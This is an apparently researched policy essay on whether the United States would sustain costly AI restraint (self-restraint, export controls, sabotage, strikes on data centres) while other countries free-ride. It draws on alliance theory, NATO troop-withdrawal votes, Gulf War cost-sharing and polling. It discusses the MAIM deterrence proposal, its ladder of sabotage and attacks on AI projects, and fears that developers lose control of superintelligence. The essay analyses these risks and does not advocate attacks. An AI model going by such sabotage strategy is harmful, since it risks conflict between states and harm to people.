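# Would American politics keep paying to restrain AI if no other country paid?

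## What would the United States be paying for, and why might it pay alone?

AI restraint means limits on building or running the most dangerous artificial intelligence systems. A state can accept such limits on its own territory (self-restraint) or make another state or firm stop (enforcement). The people who call for either mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every cognitive task. They fear that its developers will lose control of it, or that one state will keep control of it and use it to dominate the rest.

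Both harms would cross borders, so preventing them would benefit other countries too. If the United States halted a reckless project somewhere, Brazil and Norway would be as safe as the United States, whether or not they had helped. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call a state that enjoys it without helping to pay for it a free rider. A state that bears nearly all the cost of enforcement while others benefit is a sole enforcer. The United States is the obvious candidate because its firms lead in AI, its laws reach much of the supply chain for advanced chips, and its armed forces and intelligence services have the widest reach of any country's.

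No country has given up much to restrain AI, so the evidence on what Americans would do is indirect. The question also assumes a US government that wants restraint, which is a large assumption. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race.

### Four ways to restrain AI, and what they cost

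Self-restraint slows growth and may give up a technological lead. Export controls reduce sales. Covert or cyber sabotage invites retaliation, and strikes on data centres risk war. These burdens differ enough that a public willing to accept one might refuse another.

Even a worldwide halt on the most advanced AI work would delay AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose such a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and list this delay among its drawbacks, even though they belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think human extinction is a likely result of the present course. A country that halted alone would lose the benefits while its rivals gained them.

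Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this fear in a table. Two states each choose whether to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2 when it could have had 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the worst one goes to a state that holds back alone.

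The table reflects a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, that winning may not bring domination, and that each state can influence whether the other races. If they are right, the 0 is too pessimistic. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, so any estimate of what the United States would lose by restraining itself depends heavily on a guess about whether China will race.

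Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat such chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, trusted firms would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips are where the records place them. The scheme is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, which are small customers, while controls aimed at China give up a far larger market. The government spends little on either, but chip firms lose sales for as long as the controls last. If a foreign supplier takes over those sales, which is known as backfill, the United States pays for restraint that it does not get.

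Sabotage is inexpensive to attempt. Hackers can corrupt a rival's training run, or an insider can tamper with its data, and the attacker may never have to admit it. The United States would suffer the damage if the victim worked out who did it and hit back at American data centres or power plants. The target could also turn out to be harmless. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

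Strikes on data centres are the most dangerous measure, because the target may be a nuclear power. That danger should be weighed against the danger of an unrestrained race, which would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states threaten to sabotage one another's AI, medium if governments keep regulating lightly as they do now, and low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements and no calculation supports them, but the ordering is plausible.

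The four costs also fall on different people at home. Export controls immediately hurt a few chip companies, which have a strong reason to lobby against them. Slower growth affects the whole population but is hard to see, since nobody can identify the medicine or pay rise that never came. Casualties affect few families but are visible to everyone.

### MAIM and the missing voters

The most discussed plan for enforcement by sabotage and force also comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable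 the project before it is finished, and that this expectation should deter it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures as a ladder. It starts with espionage against AI developers and rises through covert sabotage of training runs, overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and physical attacks on data centres to broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They hope the upper rungs will stay unused and think physical attacks "likely unnecessary". They present MAIM as an account of where great powers already stand, not as a call to attack anyone. Since the threat is mutual, American data centres would also be targets. If the United States accepted MAIM, it would bear the risks of threatening others and give up its own most ambitious AI projects because of their threats.

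Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make the sharpest reply on escalation in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American AI project would have to weigh that threat, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Their example has China as the attacker, but an American president considering sabotage of a Chinese data centre would face much the same choice. If rivals can deter sabotage, the threat of it won't restrain their AI development.

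Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that the race to superintelligence creates the danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. That may be true of the world as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether American voters would accept their share of the risk.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. One is that the threatening state has credible will, which he defines as resolve to act despite the costs to itself. In a democracy, that resolve depends on a president, enough of Congress, and a public that does not turn on them. Writers on MAIM have said little about any of these. The "Political Stability" part of *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with misinformation, censorship and job losses from automation. Hendrycks and Khoja give political resolve a single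 sentence, predicting without polling or precedent that once security experts grasp the stakes "it will not be difficult" for states to justify disruption at home and abroad. Wildeford and Delaney give it one short paragraph. They expect politics to work both for and against a settlement with China, since anti-war feeling could push Washington into one while opponents could call it weak.

### The theory that a dominant state pays anyway

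There is a respectable argument that unfairness should not stop the United States from paying alone. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models military alliances in which every country acts in its own interest and defence is at least partly a public good. Each country adds to its forces until further spending is no longer worth it to that country. A large country has more to protect, so it spends more. Its forces also deter attacks on its smaller allies, which buy little because they are already largely safe.

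As a result, the alliance as a whole spends too little, because no member counts the benefit to the others, and the larger members pay more than their proportional share. Olson and Zeckhauser supported both claims with figures from NATO and the United Nations. They observed in the published article that many people already thought the United States was carrying too much of NATO's burden. The Department of Defense paid for the research, and Zeckhauser later recalled in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* that the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, had assigned the work to them jointly.

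In the model, the large state pays out of self-interest. Olson had argued more generally in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group member who gains enough from a shared benefit will provide it even if it has to pay the whole cost itself.

The evidence fits the theory imperfectly. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years after Olson and Zeckhauser's article, notes that the meaning of their claim that America's allies are more or less free riders was still very much in doubt, and it outlines the evidence against their argument. A lumpy good is one that comes whole or not at all. Armies come in many sizes, so an alliance with free riders still gets some defence. Stopping an AI project is lumpier, so a coalition that underpays may get no restraint.

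Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, made the best-known case for a single dominant state, or hegemon, in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the world economy of the 1930s needed one country to keep it stable and had none, because Britain was no longer able to do the job and the United States was unwilling. Political scientists turned this into hegemonic stability theory. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, summarise it as the argument that an open and stable world economy is most likely when one state dominates. They describe it as the most prominent approach among their American colleagues to economic relations among the rich countries after 1945. The theory does not guarantee that the hegemon will pay, since in Kindleberger's own example the United States was strong enough to pay and declined.

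Olson and Zeckhauser explain why a big state might pay too much, but not why the others should let it choose the terms. Snidal (1985) took up this question in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. He separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the leader provides the benefit and everyone gains, from a "coercive" one, in which the leader also makes the others contribute. He objected that both strands assume that the benefit is really a public good and that states cannot organise it together.

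Both assumptions are shaky for AI. Safety from a runaway system is a public good, but American superiority over China is not, and a government could defend the same chip controls on either ground. The private gain makes it easier for Washington to pay alone, but it also means that Japan or the Netherlands, if accused of free riding, could fairly reply that they would be helping to pay for an American lead. Few countries make advanced chips or build the most advanced AI, so joint action would be difficult but much easier than among two hundred governments. If Snidal is right, when only one country pays, it may be because nobody pressed the others very hard.

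Washington could also avoid free riding by spending on resilience instead of restraint, because a country keeps most of the benefit of its own resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States neither to race nor to restrict the pace of AI, and to spend on resilience and on countering hostile AI-enabled forces. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Including restraint again raises the question of who pays.

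### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that stopping a dangerous AI project is worth 100 to the world, including 40 to the United States, and costs 30. The United States would come out 10 ahead even if it paid the full cost, so its government should pay even if it considers only the national interest. Other countries would get the remaining 60 without paying.

If voters resent being the only ones to pay, they may count this unfairness as a further cost of, say, 15. The total cost then rises to 45 for a benefit of 40, so paying alone becomes a loss of 5, even though the project is as dangerous as before and no more expensive to stop. Any penalty above 10 would make paying alone a loss. Only evidence can settle whether Americans feel such a penalty and how large it is.

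Small contributions from other countries could change whether the United States acts. If countries split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States would pay 12 of the 30, so it overpays by 18 when it pays alone. Suppose the penalty shrinks in proportion to the overpayment. If allies then contribute only 3, the United States pays 27, overpays by 15 and incurs a penalty of 12.5. The total is 39.5, just under 40, so it acts. In this example, allies change the decision by covering a tenth of the cost, though a different assumption about the penalty would change that figure.

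The sum also assumes that the action works, a weakness unrelated to fairness. Without the penalty, the United States needs a better than 75 per cent chance of success to come out ahead, because three quarters of 40 is 30. With the penalty of 15, even certain success is not enough.

Most restraint, however, requires repeated spending. In *Refining MAIM* Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers who notice the damage can restart from the last good version. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild a data centre after a strike. The table therefore gives running totals with the cost of 30 recurring every year. The result depends on whether the benefit recurs too.

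| Years of paying | US gain, if the benefit comes only once | World gain, if the benefit comes only once | US gain, if each year of delay is worth 40 to it | The same, with a penalty of 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | −20 | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| 3 | −50 | 10 | 30 | −15 |
| 4 | −80 | −20 | 40 | −20 |

If the benefit comes only once, the United States should not pay for a second year, and by the fourth year the total cost would exceed even the benefit to the whole world. If every year of delay is worth another 40, because researchers use the time to make AI safer, the first year's calculation holds every year and the United States can keep paying indefinitely. Anyone who defends recurring enforcement therefore has to show that the delay itself is useful.

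### Starting and sustaining

When the cost is repeated, resentment can also change over time. In the favourable case, the margin is 10 every year. If the penalty starts at 3 and grows by 3 each year as voters notice that nobody else is paying, the United States pays willingly for three years and stops in the fourth, when the penalty reaches 12.

A president can start many restraints on AI within a week on the strength of a frightening briefing, while their costs are still a forecast. Sustaining them means continuing after the costs are visible and the party in power may have changed. Later Congresses, and probably a later president who ran against the policy, would have to decide repeatedly not to drop it.

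The United States might have to keep choosing restraint for years or decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold back superintelligence "for some years", until states move to a more verifiable arrangement. Barnett and Scher think that learning to build it safely could take decades of research. Americans elect a new House every two years and a president every four, so the shorter estimate probably spans a change of Congress and the longer one several presidencies. All four kinds of restraint would need continued political support. Lost sales recur every quarter, and a country that holds itself back falls further behind each year that its rivals do not. Sabotage and strikes must be repeated whenever the target recovers.

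Foreign governments know when American elections are held. A rival that expects the United States to give up after three years has good reason to endure the damage and wait, and an ally that expects the same has little reason to join. If other governments doubt that the policy will last into a fourth year, spending on it in the first year can be a poor investment, even if the United States is willing to pay.

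## Has the United States gone on paying while complaining that others did not?

In 1949 the United States formed NATO, a military alliance with Canada and ten European states, and promised to help defend the other members. American politicians have complained about the price ever since, so NATO is the longest test of what they do when they think others are not paying enough. The United States has to pay every year, as it would for AI restraint. The comparison is loose in other ways, because few Americans died defending Europe in the Cold War, and a treaty made leaving NATO awkward, while no treaty obliges the United States to restrain AI.

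As early as 1951, when the Senate was debating whether to send more troops to Europe, John Stennis of Mississippi warned that the United States would have to withdraw its help unless the Europeans quickly proved that they were doing their part. *The Mansfield Amendments and the U.S. Commitment in Europe, 1966-1975* (Lázár, 2003), a thesis by a Hungarian defence official at the US Naval Postgraduate School, records the warning. The United States sent the troops, and two decades later Stennis helped lead the senators who wanted to keep them in Europe.

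### Threats to bring the troops home

Mike Mansfield, a Democrat from Montana who led the Senate majority from 1961 to 1977, spent almost ten years trying to cut the US force in Europe. He asked why 250 million Western Europeans, with great industries and long military experience, could not defend themselves against 200 million Russians who also had China to worry about. Money was central to his case, Time reported in 1971. NATO commitments cost the United States $14 billion a year and hurt its balance of payments, the difference between the money entering and leaving the country.

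Mansfield started with non-binding resolutions. Thirty senators co-sponsored the one he introduced in 1966, and 44 co-sponsored the next, in January 1967. Three months later the Johnson administration agreed with Britain and West Germany to bring 35,000 American troops home, and the West Germans promised to help stabilise the international monetary system. He welcomed the deal as a first step.

In May 1971 he tried to force a withdrawal. His amendment to a military draft bill would have barred funds for more than 150,000 troops in Europe after the end of that year, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 53*, an entry in a database of congressional votes. About 300,000 were there at the time. Lázár thinks most senators were at first inclined to approve it. President Nixon refused to compromise, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought that even a mild version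 would put the United States on the road to "Vietnamizing Europe". The White House recruited former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and NATO commanders to lobby against the amendment. It was also lucky that, in the middle of the debate, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced that he was interested in negotiating mutual cuts, which made a one-sided withdrawal look badly timed.

The amendment lost heavily, though many of its opponents shared the complaint. Edmund Muskie of Maine told the Senate, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, that he had supported Mansfield in pressing the Europeans to carry more of the burden but preferred to negotiate cuts on both sides. The New Zealand Press Association's *Troops in Europe Senate refuses to force cut* reported that senators broadly believed some reduction should follow. But a milder cap of 250,000 troops also failed in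 a vote that November, according to Voteview.

Mansfield came closest to cutting US troops overseas in September 1973. On the 25th the Senate passed an amendment by Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn that required the allies to offset the whole balance of payments deficit caused by stationing US troops in Europe. The next day it approved Mansfield's plan to cut troops overseas by 40 per cent, then reversed itself six hours later in a second vote that its procedure required. On the 27th it passed a smaller cut of 110,000, which negotiators for the two houses later dropped. Congress, tired of the Vietnam War and short of money, had come within a few votes of a large withdrawal, but only the reimbursement requirement survived.

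Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who had fought Mansfield's cuts, made the next serious threat in 1984. The allies had promised in 1978 to raise their defence spending, and Nunn used Pentagon figures to show how far short they had fallen. His amendment would have withdrawn 90,000 troops unless the allies raised spending by 3 per cent a year after inflation. "This is not a petition for divorce," he said, as quoted in Time's *The Senate takes on NATO*. President Reagan telephoned senators to lobby against the plan, and officials from several NATO governments contacted them too, according to The Press' *Senate pleases W. House* (1984). The Senate rejected the amendment and accepted a Republican compromise, which froze troop numbers at the next year's level unless the defence secretary certified that the allies had taken significant measures to meet Nunn's goals.

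Nunn's amendment may have served its purpose even though it lost. Air Force Magazine's *As Sam Nunn Sees It* (1985), an admiring profile, credits the narrow defeat with making the Europeans work harder on their munitions stockpiles. He did not reintroduce the amendment in 1985, because he accepted that economic trouble was squeezing the allies' budgets too, and he pressed for joint weapons projects instead. He still warned that he would not keep supporting some $180 billion a year for a strategy that could not work unless the Europeans did much more.

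The complaint was only partly fair. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn amendment* reported that European defence spending had risen by less than 2 per cent in 1983, but also that European defence budgets had grown by 44 per cent since 1970, against 27 per cent for the American one. It added that Europe's share of NATO spending had risen from 21.7 to 41.6 per cent in the decade after 1969. Some of that shift came from American cuts after Vietnam. Americans evidently resented how little the allies spent even though the allies' share had grown.

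The Los Angeles Times article *House Votes to Maintain U.S. Troop Levels in NATO Countries, S. Korea* (1987) describes a similar result in the House, where members complained about the allies and then rejected a plan to withdraw from South Korea by a huge margin. They also approved, by voice vote, a ban on reducing troop levels in NATO countries. The table lists the recorded votes, with tallies from Voteview, Lázár, The Press and the Los Angeles Times.

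| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | Senate: no more than 150,000 US troops in Europe | 36 | 61 |
| November 1971 | Senate: no more than 250,000 US troops in Europe | 39 | 54 |
| September 1973 | Senate: cut troops overseas by 40 per cent within three years | 49 | 46 |
| September 1973, six hours later | Senate: the same cut | 44 | 51 |
| June 1984 | Senate: withdraw 90,000 troops unless allies raise spending | 41 | 55 |
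| May 1987 | House: plan a withdrawal from South Korea | 64 | 311 |

The large withdrawal came when the danger faded. In 1990 the Senate Armed Services Committee, by then chaired by Nunn, voted 15 to 5 to pull out 50,000 troops. Alan Dixon of Illinois, who proposed the cut, argued that the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had drastically reduced the threat of invasion, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. By the middle of the decade only about 100,000 US troops remained in Europe. Yet in 1993 the House rejected a Texas Democrat's proposal to withdraw US troops from Japan, South Korea and Europe unless those allies covered the cost within three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*.

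Two features of this record matter for AI. In each fight the president worked to keep paying, so Congress never faced a president who shared its resentment. The policy was also already running, so critics had to assemble a majority while defenders only had to block one. Restraint on AI might have the same advantage once under way. It would also be exposed to what happened in 1990, because an effective policy would make the danger look smaller and voters could conclude that they no longer needed it.

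### Collecting the bill for the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sent about 540,000 troops to the region and drove the Iraqis out early the next year. America's allies paid for most of this enforcement.

The share of the Gulf War's cost that other countries covered depends on what counts as a cost. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, set out the figures in *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1991). The administration estimated the incremental cost, meaning what the government would not have spent without the war, at $61.1 billion. The total was over $100 billion because it also included about $50 billion for raising, equipping and supporting the force and other items such as forgiving Egypt's $7 billion debt. Foreign contributions had reached $53.7 billion by April 1992, according to GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm*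 (1992). That is about 88 per cent of the incremental cost and at most a little over half of the total.

The administration of the first President Bush feared that the Gulf War would wreck the federal budget and made what Los Angeles Times' *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle* calls an "all-out effort" to collect pledges. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Germany and South Korea gave the most. When payments came in slowly, members of Congress complained, and the law that funded the war banned arms sales to countries that still owed money, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War Bills Top $32 Billion in the Latest U.S. Accounting*. Nearly all of the roughly $54 billion that GAO (1991) had listed as pledged eventually arrived.

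Some estimates even showed the Treasury making a profit. In September 1991, GAO expected foreign cash to cover all the new funding the war required, leaving the $15 billion Congress had set aside unneeded. By May 1992 it had revised that view, and GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* concluded that the contributions would not fully cover the costs. The shortfall was small compared with those disputed within NATO.

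Three of the biggest donors were oil states close to the fighting, and the other three relied on American protection and did not want to send combat troops. A coalition against a dangerous AI project might include similar countries, rich ones that feared the project but could not stop it themselves. They could reimburse a strike or a sabotage campaign fairly easily. Compensating the United States for a slower AI industry would be much harder, because nobody can reliably estimate the value of a lost lead. Because the allies paid, Congress never had to decide whether to pay for the whole war.

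### The 5 per cent pledge and the America First texts

Donald Trump makes the same complaint as Mansfield and Nunn, but as president. His threat has also been blunter. At a rally in February 2024 he said he would encourage Russia to do whatever it wanted to allies that did not pay.

At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies responded to Trump's threats by pledging to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence, up from a target of 2 per cent, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. The pledge includes 3.5 per cent for troops, equipment and ammunition and 1.5 per cent for related investment such as infrastructure. The allies have until 2035 to reach the target. Trump joined the other leaders in reaffirming the promise of mutual defence. No earlier American threat had drawn so large a promise from the allies, but they broke the one they made in 1978, which is a reason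 not to count the new spending until it happens.

The administration's view of such bargains, America First, is now official doctrine. It holds that US commitments must bring direct US gains and that allies must pay for their own defence. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens with a chapter on how American strategy "Went Astray" and on the president's "Necessary, Welcome Correction". One of its priorities is titled "Burden-Sharing and Burden Shifting". The administration uses it to declare an end to the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas", in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Burden-shifting goes further than burden-sharing because it would let Washington pay less, rather than only asking others to add to what it pays.

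In the National Defense Strategy that followed in January 2026, the Pentagon tells neighbours from Canada to South America to "do their part to defend our shared interests", and adds that where they do not, the United States will "take focused, decisive action" to advance its own, according to Fortune (2026). This form of America First is compatible with the United States acting as sole enforcer when others free-ride, provided the president sees a concrete American gain. Stopping a foreign AI project that threatened the United States could qualify, while a policy presented mainly as a benefit to the world probably would not.

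How much weight these texts deserve is debatable. *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that such documents do not constrain a president, that few administrations have followed theirs faithfully, and that events soon overtake them. CNAS (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, doubts that any such strategy could make clear whether the president wants to retreat to the Western Hemisphere or only to scale back a role that stays global.

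### A bargaining tool or a break?

On one reading, nothing essential has changed. The political scientist Brian Blankenship, in *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), argues that Washington wants both to save money and to keep influence over its allies, and that these goals conflict because its influence shrinks once allies can defend themselves. It therefore presses allies to contribute more when it is short of resources or when they are strong enough to contribute much, and it mixes threats of abandonment with assurances of protection. On this view, American resentment is useful in bargaining. Lázár makes a similar point about Mansfield, whose proposals let successive administrations negotiate with Europe from a better position because the danger from Congress was real.

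If allies expect Washington to pay anyway, as Olson and Zeckhauser's model implies, they can ignore such threats. Trump's admirers can say that his evident indifference to the alliance solves this problem, because allies who believe he might leave will pay to keep him. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump Administration's National Security Strategy* tells European governments, on much the same basis, that they must deliver on defence investment if they want to keep the United States engaged.

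On the rival reading, the second Trump term is a break with the past, and the United States is leaving whether or not the allies pay. Washington's actions after it got the pledge it wanted should help show which reading is right, because if it had been bargaining, it would be expected to keep its side of the deal.

Troop levels so far mostly support the bargaining account. In October 2025 the Pentagon decided not to replace a brigade that was going home from Romania and nearby countries, a cut of perhaps a thousand from a force of more than 80,000. Congress then limited further cuts through the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which bars the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days unless it certifies to Congress that the reduction serves the national interest. In 1971, by contrast, the Senate tried to bring troops home and the White House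 had to stop it.

Defence spending did not fall either. The budget law of July 2025 added roughly $150 billion for the US armed forces, so the administration's complaints about allies were not an attempt to cut total defence spending. It wants the money spent on American strength, with less going to protect others.

Aid to Ukraine is a counterexample, because the United States went from leading donor to arms supplier within a year or so of a change of president. In April 2024 Congress approved about $61 billion connected with Ukraine's defence. It passed nothing comparable in 2025, and from that July Washington had its European allies buy American weapons for Ukraine. The defence authorisation act kept only a small programme of direct help, at $400 million a year. Resentment of Europe was one reason, but Trump also wanted a quick settlement with Russia, and many Republicans had come to doubt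 that the war was worth funding.

The United States kept paying where a treaty, deployed troops and a supportive majority in Congress made stopping difficult, as in Germany. It stopped where each year's payment needed a new decision and nothing obliged it to continue, as with Ukraine. AI restraint currently has no treaty or deployed troops behind it, so on this evidence it looks more like Ukraine than Germany. Anyone who wanted it to last would have reason to seek a treaty or statute before the first change of government.

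### Do voters share the resentment?

After decades of complaints from politicians, only about one American in five wanted to reduce the US commitment to NATO or withdraw from it. Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* reports a poll from February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran, in which 14 per cent wanted to reduce the commitment and 7 per cent wanted to withdraw. Another 49 per cent wanted to keep it as it was, and 28 per cent wanted to increase it.

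| Preferred US commitment to NATO, February 2026 | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase | 28% | 49% | 6% |
| Keep as now | 49% | 48% | 52% |
| Decrease | 14% | about 0% | 28% |
| Withdraw | 7% | about 0% | 13% |

Forty-one per cent of Republicans are discontented, enough to matter in a primary election but short of a majority. Democrats have moved in the opposite direction. The share who want a bigger commitment rose by 22 points after 2024, and Gallup connects their attachment to the alliance with Trump's attacks on it. So a president who denounces free riders can make the other party more willing to pay. Opinion on foreign aid shows the same pattern over a longer period. In 2009, 58 per cent of Democrats thought the United States spent too much. Now 58 per cent think it spends too little, while 61 per cent of Republicans still say too much.

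Americans also rank their own safety above help for others. In the same poll, 80 per cent called preventing the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction a very important goal, compared with 65 per cent for defending allies' security and 46 per cent for protecting weaker nations. Supporters of AI restraint would want people to see it as similar to preventing the spread of these weapons. However, the questions did not include what each goal would cost, so the answers don't show how much people would pay for it.

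Public support for US commitments abroad has weakened somewhat in the most recent figures. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) covers a survey of 2,508 adults from 4 to 12 November 2026. Told that all NATO members must respond if one is attacked, 68 per cent supported a US response with military force, down from 76 per cent a year earlier, and 18 per cent opposed it. The reminder of the obligation probably raised support. The share who preferred the United States to take the lead in international affairs fell from 64 to 57 per cent, while 39 per cent wanted a less engaged role, a record for the survey.

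The war with Iran had come in between, and the allies had refused to help in the Strait of Hormuz, so the fall could reflect anger at the allies or tiredness with the war. The share who regard Canada as an ally fell from 84 to 73 per cent, and the share who regard Britain as one fell from 86 to 78, which hints at anger at the allies. But Trump had also quarrelled publicly with Canada, and confidence in the US military, which has nothing to do with free riding, fell in the same survey.

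The parties differ widely on whether the United States should compromise for the sake of other countries. Wike, Schulman and colleagues (2026) found in *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other*, a Pew Research Center report, that 65 per cent of adults thought the United States should take other countries' interests into account on major issues even if that meant compromise. Among Democrats the figure was 84 per cent, while 53 per cent of Republicans preferred to follow American interests even when other countries strongly disagreed. The two parties would need different reasons to support the same restraint, and the next Republican president could easily attack a policy that Democrats had begun as a service to the world.

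## Do Americans refuse to act when other countries do not join?

Most Americans say the United States should not act abroad without its allies. The share who say so varies with the wording of the question, how directly the crisis threatens the United States, and the respondent's party, though party made little difference in the 1990s.

### Polls on acting alone

Gallup's *Americans' Views on the Nation's Global Image and Power* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of adults surveyed from 2 to 16 February 2026 thought the United States should not act in international crises without its allies' backing, while 27 per cent thought it should be willing to act alone. When Gallup last asked, in 1998, 72 per cent opposed acting alone and 21 per cent favoured it. The national figures moved by only about six points over a period that included two long wars and two Trump election victories.

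The question, as Gallup describes it, is very general. Allied "backing" could mean troops, money or a statement of approval, and respondents had to imagine the crisis themselves. The same person might oppose acting alone in a distant civil war but support it if a missile were heading for Seattle.

*War President* (2026), a report from the Institute for Global Affairs, a research group within the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives a higher figure from a looser question. In its survey of 1,000 voting-age Americans, 78 per cent thought it important to have support from allies and international organisations before using force. The survey took place in late April, during a fragile ceasefire in the war with Iran. But people can think allied support important and still favour going ahead without it. Some Americans probably hold both views, since the 78 per cent and Gallup's 27 per cent add up to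 more than 100.

A RealClear Opinion Research poll is more informative because it let voters say that the United States should intervene with strong allies, intervene even without them, or not intervene. Draeger (2026) reports the poll, which surveyed 1,000 voters on 25 and 26 March, in *The Long Decline of Support for U.S. Intervention*. For two of the situations in the poll, Draeger gives only the share who would not intervene.

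| Situation | With strong allies | Even without them | Should not intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dictatorship into a democracy | 37% | 17% | 35% |
| A dictator is killing large numbers of his own people | 42% | 29% | 17% |
| Keeping a nuclear weapon from terrorists | not given | not given | 10% |
| An ally is under attack | not given | not given | 8% |

People who would intervene without allies would presumably also intervene with them. On that assumption, having allies raises support for replacing a dictatorship from 17 to 54 per cent, and support for stopping mass killing from 29 to 71 per cent. The share willing to intervene without allies was also 12 points higher for stopping mass killing, the graver cause.

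Of the four cases, nuclear terrorism is the most like a dangerous AI project, because the harm could reach Americans at home. Only 10 per cent of voters would do nothing about it, but the other 90 per cent include people who were unsure, and Draeger does not say how many of the rest would insist on allies. If willingness to act alone keeps rising with the seriousness of the danger, more than 29 per cent would probably act alone against nuclear terrorism, but that could still be less than half.

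Small changes in wording changed the answers a lot. When the pollsters asked directly whether it would be acceptable to get involved in changing another country from a dictatorship to a democracy, only 24 per cent said yes, and 56 per cent wanted to stay out of other countries' affairs. Yet 54 per cent had favoured intervention when strong allies were one of the options. When the pollsters showed a line from John F. Kennedy without his name, 74 per cent agreed that the United States would "pay any price, bear any burden" for liberty. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and general support for AI restraint would deserve the same suspicion until somebody specified what Americans would have to give up.

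### The new gap between the parties

The stable national figures hide two large changes that almost cancelled each other out.

| Gallup | Only with allies, 1998 | Only with allies, 2026 | Alone if necessary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 72% | about two-thirds | 27% |
| Republicans | 77% | 43% | 48% |
| Independents | 70% | 63% | 27% |
| Democrats | 71% | 88% | 8% |

In 1998 Republicans were slightly more reluctant to act alone than Democrats were. Since then opposition to acting alone has fallen by 34 points among Republicans and risen by 17 among Democrats.

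This could be a lasting change in what the parties believe. In the same survey, 92 per cent of Republicans said it was important for the United States to be the world's leading military power, against 43 per cent of Democrats. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Reckless Peacemaker?* (2025) found that nearly four in five Republicans backed strikes on drug cartels in Latin America even without the local government's approval, while the public as a whole split 44 to 42. A local government's consent differs from an ally's help, but the result suggests that many Republicans will accept unilateral force against a danger they consider close to home.

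The change could also reflect who is president. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, held the office in 1998. In the weeks before the 2026 survey, as Gallup notes, US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Donald Trump had pressed for Greenland to become American. Many people must have heard a question about acting alone as a question about Trump. Opinion on related questions moves faster than people usually change their principles. The Reagan Institute (2026), the policy arm of Ronald Reagan's presidential foundation, found that the share of Democrats who want the United States to be more engaged and take the lead in the world fell from 65 to 55 per cent in one year, while the Republican share rose from 69 to 71.

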